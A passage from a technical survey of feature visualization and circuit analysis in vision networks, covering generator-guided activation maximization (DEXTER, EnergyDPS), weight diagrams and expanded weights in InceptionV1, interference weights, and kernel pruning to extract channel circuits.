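The low scores of MACO and the baseline show that a high logit for one class doesn't keep the other logits low. The CLIP column is more informative, because noise that fools the original network is unlikely to fool CLIP in the same way. For ViT-L-16, CLIP did slightly better on VITAL's images than on real ImageNet photographs, on which it scored 65%.

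These results don't make VITAL a better way to find out what a hidden unit responds to. Its references for a hidden unit are the top natural examples, so it misses anything those examples don't show, such as the flowers in Yosinski and colleagues' example. VITAL is also slower for hidden units, taking two to three minutes per image compared with about 40 seconds for a class.

### Searching through a generator

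A *generator network* turns a short code z into a realistic image G(z). *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used such networks as priors for activation maximization. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

z∗ = arg max a(G(z))

If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg, where the matrix J gives the effect of each code entry on each pixel. A noise pattern in g contributes nothing to Jᵀg if it is orthogonal to every image change that a small change in the code can produce, so it does not affect the code update, however strongly it would activate the unit.

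Diffusion models have since become the usual generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until an image remains. Many accept a text prompt that steers the result. *Diffexplainer* (2024) keeps the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and optimizes the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. These vectors can take values that correspond to no word, so the optimized prompt is unreadable.

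Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words:

1. Write a prompt with some fixed text and several blanks, and put a few trainable vectors in front of it.
2. Give both to BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. BERT itself stays fixed, but the trainable vectors influence which words it chooses.
3. Pick one word per blank with the Gumbel-softmax, a form of random choice that lets gradients through.
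4. Translate the words into the vocabulary of the image generator, Stable Diffusion, and generate an image.
5. Run the classifier on the image and send the gradient of the target back through all these stages to the trainable vectors.

The gradient is too weak to be of much use by the time it reaches the vectors. DEXTER therefore records the word that has done best on average so far for each blank, and also trains the vectors to make BERT predict that word.

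Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 images for each and counting how many activated the class. DEXTER averaged 75, against 12 without the extra training signal and 65 for a prompt containing only the class name. Its lead over the class name was negligible, at 88 to 86, in the 15 classes whose dataset annotations pointed to features of the object itself. The lead was larger, at 63 to 43, in the 15 whose annotations pointed to incidental features such as the background. So for ordinary classes, Stable Diffusion does nearly as well with the class name alone, and the search helps mainly where the classifier relies on something the name doesn't suggest. For one classifier's "dog sled" class, for example, none of the five most active units in the second-to-last layer responded to a sled.

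Prompts work poorly for hidden units that no phrase describes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran DEXTER on a sparse feature of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Optimizing free vectors, as *Diffexplainer* does, produced high activations, but many of the images had little in common with the top natural examples.

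### The closest distribution to natural images

Zhou and colleagues argue that the right explanation of a unit is a distribution over images rather than one best image. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images. The explanation is another distribution q, which should favour images that activate the unit but otherwise stay as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

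KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

This is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The task is to minimize it subject to a minimum mean activation, Σ q(x)a(x) ≥ m. If natural images already average m, the answer is p itself. Otherwise it is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and β is the positive number that brings the mean activation to exactly m. The proof is short. Take any distribution q whose mean activation is at least m and write out its divergence from q_β:

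0 ≤ KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β Σ q(x)a(x) + log Z

Rearranging gives KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z. Only q_β reaches this lower bound, because KL(q‖q_β) is zero only when q = q_β. Each attainable m corresponds to one β, since the mean activation rises steadily with β. Zhou and colleagues call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. The constraint is soft because only the average activation has to reach m.

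Suppose that there are three types of image:

| Image type | Activation | Share among natural images (β = 0) | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Less common | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rare | 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| *Mean activation* | | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.28 |

At β = 1, the weights before division by Z are 0.90 × 1, 0.09 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 20.1, which add up to 1.35. Dividing each by 1.35 gives the shares in the table. Plain maximization would show only the rare type at any setting, so a viewer would not learn that the less common type also activates the unit.

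Selecting images by a threshold has a different fault. If we keep every image with an activation above zero, 90% of them barely activate the unit. The mean activation is 1.2 and the divergence from p is log 10, or 2.30. The soft constraint reaches the same mean at β = log 4, with shares of 0.47, 0.19 and 0.34 and a divergence of only 1.02, but nearly half of its images don't activate the unit at all. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee an informative set of images, and β has to be fairly large before most samples show something about the unit.

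Ordinary activation maximization with a penalty R fits into the same scheme. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty acts as a crude prior. In high dimensions, the most probable image can look unlike any typical sample. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image followed an independent standard normal distribution, and the activation were w·x for a vector w of length 10. At β = 1, the most probable image would be w itself. Typical samples would be w plus ordinary variation, with a length of about 388, so the most probable image would lack almost everything they contain.

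### Sampling with EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues draw samples with a method that they call energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling, or EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model that takes no prompt as a stand-in for p:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one.
3. Run the network under study on this estimate and compute the unit's activation.
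4. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the noisy image.
5. Take the diffusion model's normal denoising step, then move the image along the gradient by an amount proportional to β.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

The gradient comes directly from the unit, so generating the image doesn't require a description in words. Zhou and colleagues switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen cap.

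EnergyDPS only approximates q_β. Exact sampling would need, at each noise level, the average of exp(βa(x)) over the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. EnergyDPS uses the activation of the average clean image instead. Suppose two clean images are equally likely, with activations of 0 and 3, and their blurred average has an activation of 0. At β = 1, the logarithm of the exact average is log((1 + e³)/2), or about 2.4, while the approximation gives 0. The error should shrink when little noise remains and the estimate is sharp, but by then the layout of the picture is mostly settled. The paper's proof that guided diffusion produces q_β applies to the exact version.

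The main experiment used sparse features from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues chose 100 features at random from those with high activations and tuned each method to reach a similar activation. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality that need no reference image, and higher is better:

| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Seconds per image |
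|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 48 |
| *Diffexplainer* | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 96 |

Four human raters also found EnergyDPS's images clearer on average. Its QualiCLIP advantage over MACO was larger in an early layer (0.72 to 0.44), but both scored 0.43 in a later one. The comparison may also understate MACO's performance, because the paper's appendix describes its MACO baseline as optimizing pixels directly, whereas the original optimizes phases with fixed magnitudes.

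Varying β reveals responses that a single optimized image can't show. One feature responded weakly to green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball in view. As the activation rose, the samples increasingly showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings became more varied. An experimenter using plain maximization would probably have named the feature "tennis ball" and missed its weaker response to the court.

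Stronger guidance also takes the samples further from natural images, so EnergyDPS reduces the conflict between activation and naturalness but doesn't remove it. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues measured the kernel inception distance, a relative of FID, between guided and unguided samples. It rose from 30 at a mean activation of 6 to 65 at a mean activation of 16, while two unguided sets differed by only 0.3.

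### Does the prior supply the object?

Both Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues object to learned generators on the ground that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. The formula for q_β makes the objection precise. For any two images x and y,

log(q_β(x)/q_β(y)) = log(p(x)/p(y)) + β(a(x) − a(y))

If both images activate the unit equally, the last term is zero and their relative probability depends only on the prior. Suppose a unit responds to a patch of brown fur, and in natural images such a patch is part of a whole dog 99 times as often as it fills the frame. Then 99% of the samples show dogs at every value of β, and a viewer will call the unit a dog detector.

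Zhou and colleagues' experiments show how easily content from sources other than the feature can enter the optimized image. They added a second source of guidance to EnergyDPS, which rewarded resemblance to a text description of a great white shark. The images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They present this as a reason not to mix other goals into the search, but the result also applies to priors. Many very different images activate the feature about equally, so anything else that influences the search determines which of them it finds.

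The quality scores can't establish whether an image shows what the unit detects, because a diffusion model produces good-looking images either way. Zhou and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a diffusion model trained only on faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM hardly changed, but the face model still beat MACO on both measures. Few of the 100 features can have been about faces, so the scores must largely reflect the diffusion prior.

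DEXTER's check for outside influence is also limited. Carnemolla and colleagues began the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the search still recovered features of the right class. The search can therefore recover from a bad starting prompt, but this test doesn't measure how much of the final image consists of details, such as whiskers and grass, that Stable Diffusion added because they usually appear in pictures of tigers.

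Defenders of strong priors can reply that every readable optimized image depends on assumptions. A penalty on total variation favours smooth areas, and MACO imposes an average spectrum. Zhou and colleagues add that DINOv3 is a model of natural images, so it makes sense to look for the meaning of its features in natural images. A unit's response to a pattern that never occurs in photographs may also have little to do with what the unit does when the model is in use. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

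The prior also matters less when the experimenter compares units. The same diffusion model shapes every picture, so consistent differences between two units' pictures must come from the units. *DiG-IN* (2023) used diffusion guidance in this way to distinguish four neurons of an ImageNet classifier that all responded to some kind of water. The objection also changes when the diffusion model is the network under study, as in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, because the model's additions to a picture are then part of what the experimenter wants to learn. But that method starts the search from an image that the model generated with the target feature amplified, so an object in the final picture may be left over from the starting image.

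An experimenter can measure some of the prior's contribution. Running the diffusion model from the same starting noise with β = 0 shows what it would have generated without the unit's influence. Repeating the search with a prior trained on different images shows which content depends on the prior. The most direct check is to edit the finished picture. If painting over the dog's head leaves the activation unchanged, the head wasn't needed to produce that activation.

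Images made without a learned prior are better evidence of whether a unit itself encodes an object. If a dog's face appears in MACO's cloudy noise, it can't have come from a generator. These images also work better for units that detect edges or textures, which a diffusion model tends to embed in a scene, and for networks that take inputs the available diffusion models don't cover, such as microscope images. They are essential for finding unnatural patterns that could trigger a unit, because a strong prior excludes such patterns by design. Samples from a strong prior, however, are usually more useful for predicting how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, provided that the experimenter has checked which parts of them affect the activation.

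## Reading the connections between channels in adjacent layers

An optimized image can show what excites a channel, but not how the network computes the channel's response. The weights contain that information, and optimized images make them readable by giving provisional labels to the channels that the weights connect.

### Weight diagrams

To draw a weight diagram from the array of weights between two layers, [x offset, y offset, input channel, output channel]:

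1. Fix the output channel, which leaves one small kernel for each input channel.
2. Rank the input channels by the size of their kernels. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
3. Draw each of the top kernels as a grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones.
4. Put the input channel's optimized image beside its kernel, and the output channel's image at the end of the row.

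A positive weight in the upper left of a grid means that the input channel's pattern excites the output channel when the pattern appears above and to the left of the output position. A negative weight there means that the pattern inhibits the output channel.

Many of InceptionV1's 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 convolutions come after a *bottleneck*, a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the layer to far fewer channels. Bottleneck channels are often polysemantic, so *Visualizing Weights* recommends skipping them by multiplying the weights of the two convolutions together. This ignores the nonlinearity between the convolutions. Layer mixed3a has 256 channels, so a channel with a 5-by-5 kernel in the next layer, mixed3b, has 6,400 of these combined weights, and a diagram with six input channels shows 150 of them.

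Diagrams for several related channels are more convincing than a diagram for one. In the curve detectors, the arc of positive weights rotates with the orientation of the output channel, which would be unlikely if the labels were wrong. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the algorithm read from InceptionV1's weights to build an artificial network by hand. The artificial curve detectors responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations. So the algorithm can produce most of the known behaviour, though InceptionV1's curve detectors also have many small weights that nobody has explained.

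### The car detector and the dog-head circuit

The connections into the car detector in layer mixed4c are easy to read. The kernels from window detectors have their positive weights at the top, and the kernels from wheel detectors have theirs at the bottom. Wheels at the top therefore wouldn't excite the channel in the same way, so the arrangement of the parts matters. A picture of a car with windows and wheels wouldn't be enough to show this.

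The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Olah and colleagues found that the network has two mirrored sets of channels, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and that each set inhibits the other. Later channels take positive input from both sets and respond to a head facing either way. The kernels show that channels for a head with a neck receive excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the kernels that combine the two sets, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts meet at the same point.

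None of this is visible in the optimized image of the final channel, which shows a dog's head with impossible geometry. A channel that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts could produce the same image. The weights are good evidence against that explanation, but they don't rule it out. Olah and colleagues also saw more direct connections from parts of the head to the later detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways, and they had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

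### Maximizing directions taken from the weights

A weight diagram separates the kernels by input channel. One can also separate them by position. At offset d, output channel j has one weight for each of the C input channels, and together these weights make a direction in the input layer:

v_d = (K_1j(d), K_2j(d), …, K_Cj(d))

Maximizing this direction gives a picture of what the output channel responds to at that position. *Visualizing Weights* does this for every position of a car detector's kernel and arranges the pictures in a grid, which shows windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The grid is compact, but if one position responds to several unrelated things, a single picture can't show them properly.

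Negative weights also tend not to show up in these pictures. The input channels can't go below zero, so the search can at best keep an inhibiting channel at zero. A position that dog fur strongly inhibits may therefore look much like one where fur has no effect. Maximizing −v_d shows the inhibiting patterns with little computation.

When a family of channels draws on the same few kinds of input, factorizing the weights can simplify them further. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 channels in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. They often fire where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background. Their strongest inputs from the earlier layer conv2d2 fall into two clusters, and the clusters are the same for every detector. To check this, the researchers used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the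 kernels as

K_ij(d) ≈ s_j1(d) · c_1i + s_j2(d) · c_2i

Each c is a list of non-negative coefficients over the input channels, and all the detectors share these lists. Each s is a small grid of positive and negative weights that belongs to one detector.

A toy kernel with two positions and four input channels shows why the coefficients should be non-negative:

| Position | Fine texture A | Fine texture B | Smooth area C | Smooth area D |
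|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Right | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One unrestricted factor, (2, 1, −2, −1), would reproduce the whole table, but its optimized image would show fine texture and leave the smooth-area channels off. The non-negative version needs two factors, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1), with grids of (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2), and each factor gets its own image.

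For the real detectors, one factor's optimized image showed generic high-frequency texture and the other's showed a low-frequency pattern. No single channel dominated the high-frequency factor, whose five largest coefficients ran from 0.93 to 0.55. The images couldn't show whether the factors respond to frequency in general or only to particular textures, so the researchers measured the factors' responses to artificial wave patterns. The responses depended on frequency but little on orientation.

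The bottleneck before mixed3a may have helped NMF find such clean factors, because it already forces the weights through a few shared channels. But the researchers recovered similar factors in other networks, including ones without this bottleneck. The factors may also explain why the optimized images of these detectors show green and magenta on the textured side, because bright greens and magentas slightly activate the high-frequency factor. A viewer who had not seen the weights might have dismissed the colours as an artifact.

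Factorization doesn't always make the connections easier to read. A boundary detector responds to a change in texture in either direction, and *Visualizing Weights* warns that basic NMF puts both directions into one component. The network's nonlinearities also act on channels rather than factors. And if every output channel has its own set of factors, the diagrams become hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

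### Expanded weights and cancellation

Sometimes the informative connection runs between channels that are several layers apart. Suppose W_mi is the weight from input i to middle channel m, and V_km is the weight from m to output k. The *expanded weight* from i to k is

E_ki = Σ_m V_km · W_mi

The same idea applies to convolutions, with kernels. Software can compute the result as a gradient through a copy of the network with its nonlinearities removed or replaced with linear operations. The shortest case is multiplying out a bottleneck.

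Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the individual layers do. Channel 208 of mixed3b detects black and white in the centre of its window. Its strongest inputs are five channels in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back combines the effects of these connections and shows that the channel responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

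The approximation fails when the nonlinearity does the important work. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture to the left and right of a vertical line. Two middle channels compute

A = relu(L − R) and B = relu(R − L)

where relu(z) = max(0, z). The output channel adds them, giving A + B = |L − R|, so it responds to a change in texture in either direction. The expanded weight from L is 1 × 1 through A plus 1 × (−1) through B, which is zero. The weight from R is zero for the same reason.

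| L | R | A | B | Actual output | Output predicted from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone reading only the expanded weights would conclude that neither input affects the output, even though the output depends only on those two inputs. *Visualizing Weights* gives a real example. Channel 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors, which in turn excite a boundary detector, channel 345 of mixed3b. Yet the expanded weights between channels 89 and 345 nearly cancel. Expanded weights could mislead in the same way for the dog-head circuit, because its two pathways inhibit each other before a later channel adds them.

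Gradients on particular images avoid the problem. In the first row of the table, the output's gradient is +1 for L and −1 for R; in the second row, the signs are reversed. Averaging the gradients over a dataset in which both cases are equally common would give zero again, so one has to keep the cases separate. *Visualizing Weights* suggests factorizing the gradients from many images, or finding the largest gradient that any image can produce. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses a simpler method, adding up positive and negative influences separately, which would give L an excitatory connection of 1 and an inhibitory connection of −1.

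### Weight size and contribution

Ranking inputs by weight can put the wrong channels at the top of a diagram. An input with a weight of 0.5 and a typical activation of 0.2 contributes 0.1 to the output channel, while an input with a weight of 0.2 and a typical activation of 3 contributes 0.6. Ranking by weight would put the first one higher, even though the second contributes six times as much.

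The size of a single weight is partly arbitrary. Because relu(10z) = 10 · relu(z), multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling would change the channel's position in every diagram of the next layer, even though its contributions would stay the same.

Recent methods therefore multiply the weight by the activation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, scores each connection between sparse features by multiplying the source's activation by a "virtual weight", which is the source's linear effect on the target for the current input. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measures how much each channel of the classifier ResNet-50 contributes to the final output instead of to the next layer. It uses Integrated Gradients,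 a method whose contributions add up to the output, on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Contributions occupied fewer positions than activations, so a channel can evidently be active over much of an image but affect the prediction in only a few places.

Contributions vary from image to image, whereas a weight diagram is meant to apply to all images. Contributions can be averaged over images, but the average hides channels that are rarely active. If the channel with an activation of 3 were active on only one image in a hundred, its average contribution would be 0.006, far below the other channel's 0.1, even though it would be the more important input on that one image. Showing the highest contribution beside the average would reveal such cases.

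Automatic methods also start from scores like these. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extended the original circuits approach by repeatedly computing and refining the strength of connections between adjacent layers. Pruning methods go further and remove every connection that a chosen channel doesn't need.

### Interference weights

A large connection between two units can serve no purpose, even when both units are labelled correctly. Superposition forces both features and the connections between them to share dimensions, which creates unwanted connections called *interference weights*.

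Suppose a network's only task is to copy five features from one layer to the next through a two-dimensional space. It can give each feature one of five directions, spaced 72 degrees apart. The effective weight from a feature to its own copy is 1. The weight is cos 72°, or 0.31, to each of its two neighbours' copies and cos 144°, or −0.81, to each of the other two. None of these cross-connections helps with copying, but a reader who saw the weight of −0.81 in a diagram could easily invent a reason for one feature to inhibit the other.

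In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks of this kind, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complicated model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Heuristics based on average contributions looked promising as an alternative to a cutoff, but they describe the work as very preliminary.

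Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, sparse features and output logits, about 331 million in total. They then measured two properties. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities:

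½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, p is the model's output distribution, and E is the average over the training text. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from the same token, because other connections usually push the score of "utions" back down. Sorting by effectiveness ranks plausible upper-case endings such as "T" and "E" above it. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connect it to pieces of Chinese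 characters, as expected.

Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of the weights and raise the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. The remaining weights are still far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which implies well over a hundred million helpful weights in the whole model, although many have tiny effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that finding a better set of units for describing the model matters more than finding a better way to rank connections.

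They also found the opposite of the cancellation in the boundary detector, where a real effect doesn't show up in the weights. A feature that responds to line breaks has its largest positive weights from token positions, but a second set of position signals, arriving through attention, almost exactly offsets them. Position therefore has little effect on when the feature fires, despite the large weights.

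The percentages may be quite different in an image classifier. But InceptionV1's bottlenecks also force many channels through a few, so some of the unexplained small weights in its diagrams are probably interference.

### Branches and sparse features in InceptionV1

Each of InceptionV1's "mixed" layers has four parallel branches whose outputs the network joins. *Branch Specialization* (2021) shows that related channels tend to be in the same branch. All 30 curve-related channels of mixed3b are in its 5-by-5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. In mixed3a, all nine detectors that distinguish black and white from colour are in the 5-by-5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 channels. The odds of this by chance are below 1 in 10²⁰ for the curve-related channels and 1 in 10⁸ for the colour detectors.

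Kernel size alone doesn't explain this. Curves need a wide window, but the 5-by-5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors. *Branch Specialization* suggests a feedback loop during training, in which the first half of a branch develops features that the second half can use, and the second half comes to rely on them. Branches may also reinforce a grouping that would exist without them. In the unbranched first layers of InceptionV1, the largest component of a singular value decomposition of the absolute weights separates colour channels from black-and-white ones. Branch specialization helps when drawing weight diagrams, because a channel's relatives, and the inputs they share, are likely to be in the same branch.

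The later layers are harder to study because more of their channels are polysemantic. Researchers can split each channel into its separate patterns, or draw the diagram between sparse features instead. The connection between a feature with direction u in one layer and a feature with direction v in the next is uWvᵀ, where W holds the weights between the layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on separate branches of mixed3a and mixed3b. Because features in mixed4a to mixed4e often spread across branches, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained them on whole layers there, with 32 features active at a time.

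Bozoukov gives an example that runs through three layers. Two features in mixed4b, for animals facing left and animals facing right, lead to one animal feature in mixed4c. That feature leads to three in mixed4d, one for fluffy white dog fur and two for dogs' legs. Besides the weight formula, Bozoukov describes a way to find such links by intervention:

1. Find the activation vector most closely related to the first feature, and remove it.
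2. Find the activation vector in the next layer that changes most.
3. Choose the feature there whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to that vector.

This procedure always returns a link, even if the best match is poor. Removing a whole activation vector also removes every other feature active at that position, so one of those features may have caused the change in the next layer. The labels are also uncertain. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as animal faces in one place and as animals near the bottom of the image in another, and reports that optimized images for the mixed4 layers are often too abstract to interpret without dataset examples.

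Bozoukov also argues that specialization continues across layers, with the 5-by-5 branches moving from animals in particular poses to particular kinds of dog. The evidence is that the 5-by-5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, accounts for about 40% of the norm of the mixed4c feature. If the 40% is a share of the squared norm, it is more than three times what a random direction would have. If it is a ratio of norms, a random direction would reach about 35%, so the result is weak.

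### Scene content that cancels in the classifier

The last set of weights in a classifier connects hidden channels to classes. The optimized images of a class's most positive inputs can partly explain it, and Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, gives a reason to look at the negative inputs too. Shu's method sends a channel's activations on a given photograph backwards through the network's gradients to produce a picture, rather than using activation maximization. Small correctors rescale the signal between stages, and Shu trains them to make the weighted sum of all the channels' pictures match the photograph.

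In four convolutional networks, the pictures for single deep channels each contained most of the scene. Shu writes the picture for channel i as

V_i = C_i · B + δ_i

where B is the content that all the pictures share, C_i is its strength in channel i, and δ_i is what distinguishes the channel. Adding the pictures with the classifier's weights w_i for one class gives

Σ w_i V_i = B · Σ w_i C_i + Σ w_i δ_i

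If two channels have C = 1 and weights of +1 and −1, the shared scene cancels, leaving δ_1 − δ_2. In Shu's experiments on photographs of birds and pets, the pictures from positively and negatively weighted channels each contained both foreground and background, but their sum was concentrated on the animal.

The shared component accounted for an average of 77% of the pictures' energy in one combination of network and dataset and 96% in another. Some of that may come from the method, because training the correctors to reproduce the photograph encourages every channel's picture to contain the whole scene. When Shu added a weak penalty that favoured concentrated pictures, the reconstructions stayed about as good. Shu also ranked channels by how much of their picture's energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat. The average probability of the correct class on other Birman photographs was 0.61 when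 the highest-ranked 70% of channels were removed from the network and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked 70% were removed. So the channels differ in ways that affect the prediction, even if their pictures share scene content. The concentration on the foreground did not appear in ViT-B/16, the only pure vision transformer Shu tested.

### One image for two channels

A weight diagram uses a separate image for each of the two connected channels. Optimizing one image for both channels might show how they work together. *Feature Visualization* did this for pairs of neurons in the same layer, and also produced series of images that change gradually from one neuron's pattern to the other's.

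Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, turned the idea into a test of which combinations are possible. Let y be the two neurons' activations, each divided by the maximum that ordinary optimization achieved, and let h be a unit vector giving the desired mixture. They maximize

(y · h)^(p+1) / (‖y‖ ‖h‖)^p

with p = 4. This is the dot product multiplied by the fourth power of the cosine. For an equal mixture, activations of (0.3, 0.3) score 0.42, whereas (1, 0) scores only 0.18, even though its total activation is higher. The search therefore can't succeed by exciting just one neuron. Hamblin and colleagues repeated it for 60 mixtures, five times each, on pairs of neurons from InceptionV1.

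One pair in conv2d2 responded to gratings with opposite orientations. The two rarely fired together on ImageNet photographs, and the search could barely activate both at once. Other pairs were also negatively correlated on photographs, but the search easily found images that excited both. This matters for weight diagrams because a negative correlation in the data can look like inhibition in the network.

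Nobody appears to have published a method that optimizes one image for two connected channels in adjacent layers. Hamblin and colleagues' objective needs only two differentiable activations, so it should work for such a pair. If the weight between the channels is negative, the objective would show whether any image can excite both at once. Finding such an image wouldn't prove the weight unimportant, since the output channel has thousands of other inputs that could compensate.

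The closest published work on connected channels makes a separate image for each end of a connection and tests the images on both ends. In the classifier ResNet18, each block adds its result to its input and applies a nonlinearity, so every input channel connects directly to the same output channel with a fixed weight of 1. Because these weights are all the same, a diagram of them would be useless. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) instead optimizes an image for each channel at three stages: the block's input, the result before the addition and the final output. An earlier study, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024), measures how strongly a channel at one stage responds to the image optimized for another. It leaves out the first block, where the gradient was often zero and the optimization couldn't start.

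The same check would be easy to add to an ordinary weight diagram. A researcher could run the output channel's optimized image through the network and record each input channel's activation at the positions where its kernel is positive. An input that has a large weight but stays inactive there had no part in exciting the output channel on that image, so its label doesn't help explain what the image shows.

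## Extracting the subnetwork that computes one channel

A weight diagram usually covers two layers and leaves out most of the kernels. The diagram of InceptionV1's car detector shows three kernels out of hundreds, and it doesn't show how the network detects a wheel. *Pruning for Interpretable, Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) addresses both problems by removing kernels from the first layer up to a chosen channel, keeping a small set that still reproduces the channel's responses.

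### Scoring and removing kernels

Let F(θ; x) be the target's activation on image x in a network with weights θ. The task is to find pruned weights θ̄ that minimize

Σ_i |F(θ; x_i) − F(θ̄; x_i)|

with no more than κ weights left. Each weight either keeps its trained value or becomes zero. Retraining isn't allowed, because the aim is to find a circuit that the network already contains, and a retrained circuit might compute the same responses in a new way.

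Nobody can try every subset. Channel 56 in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five such layers, depends on 12,864 kernels. The practical alternative is to score each kernel separately and keep the best. Imagine that every weight w has a switch c in front of it, set to 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is gone. The derivative of F with respect to c, at c = 1, is w · ∂F/∂w, so removing the weight should change F by roughly that amount. A kernel's score is the average size of this quantity over its n weights:

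S = (1/n) Σ_d |w_d · ∂F/∂w_d|

where F now stands for the target's mean activation over the image set. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, call such values kernel attribution scores. The whole procedure is:

1. Choose the target channel and a set of images. Hamblin and colleagues used 2,000 random ImageNet photographs, two from each class.
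2. Run the images through the full network and record the target's activations.
3. Compute the gradient of their mean with respect to every weight that can affect the target. These weights are in all the earlier layers and in the target's own kernels.
4. Score the kernels, keep the highest-scoring ones up to the budget, and set the others to zero.
5. Run the same images through the pruned network and correlate the target's activations with those from step 2.

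Each kernel is scored as if it were the only one removed. Suppose one kernel adds 3 to the target and another subtracts 3. Both score highly, even though removing both would leave the target unchanged. If the budget has room for only one of them, the target changes by 3. A variant called FORCE partly corrects for this by pruning in ten rounds and recomputing the scores after each.

### Weight times gradient, or activation times gradient

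Hamblin and colleagues also tested a score based on activations, ActGrad. Let a(p) be one kernel's own output at position p, before the layer adds the outputs of its other kernels to it. ActGrad averages |a(p) · ∂F/∂a(p)| over positions.

The two scores are more closely related than they look. Since a(p) = Σ_d w_d · g(p + d), where g is the input channel, the chain rule gives

Σ_p a(p) · ∂F/∂a(p) = Σ_d w_d · ∂F/∂w_d

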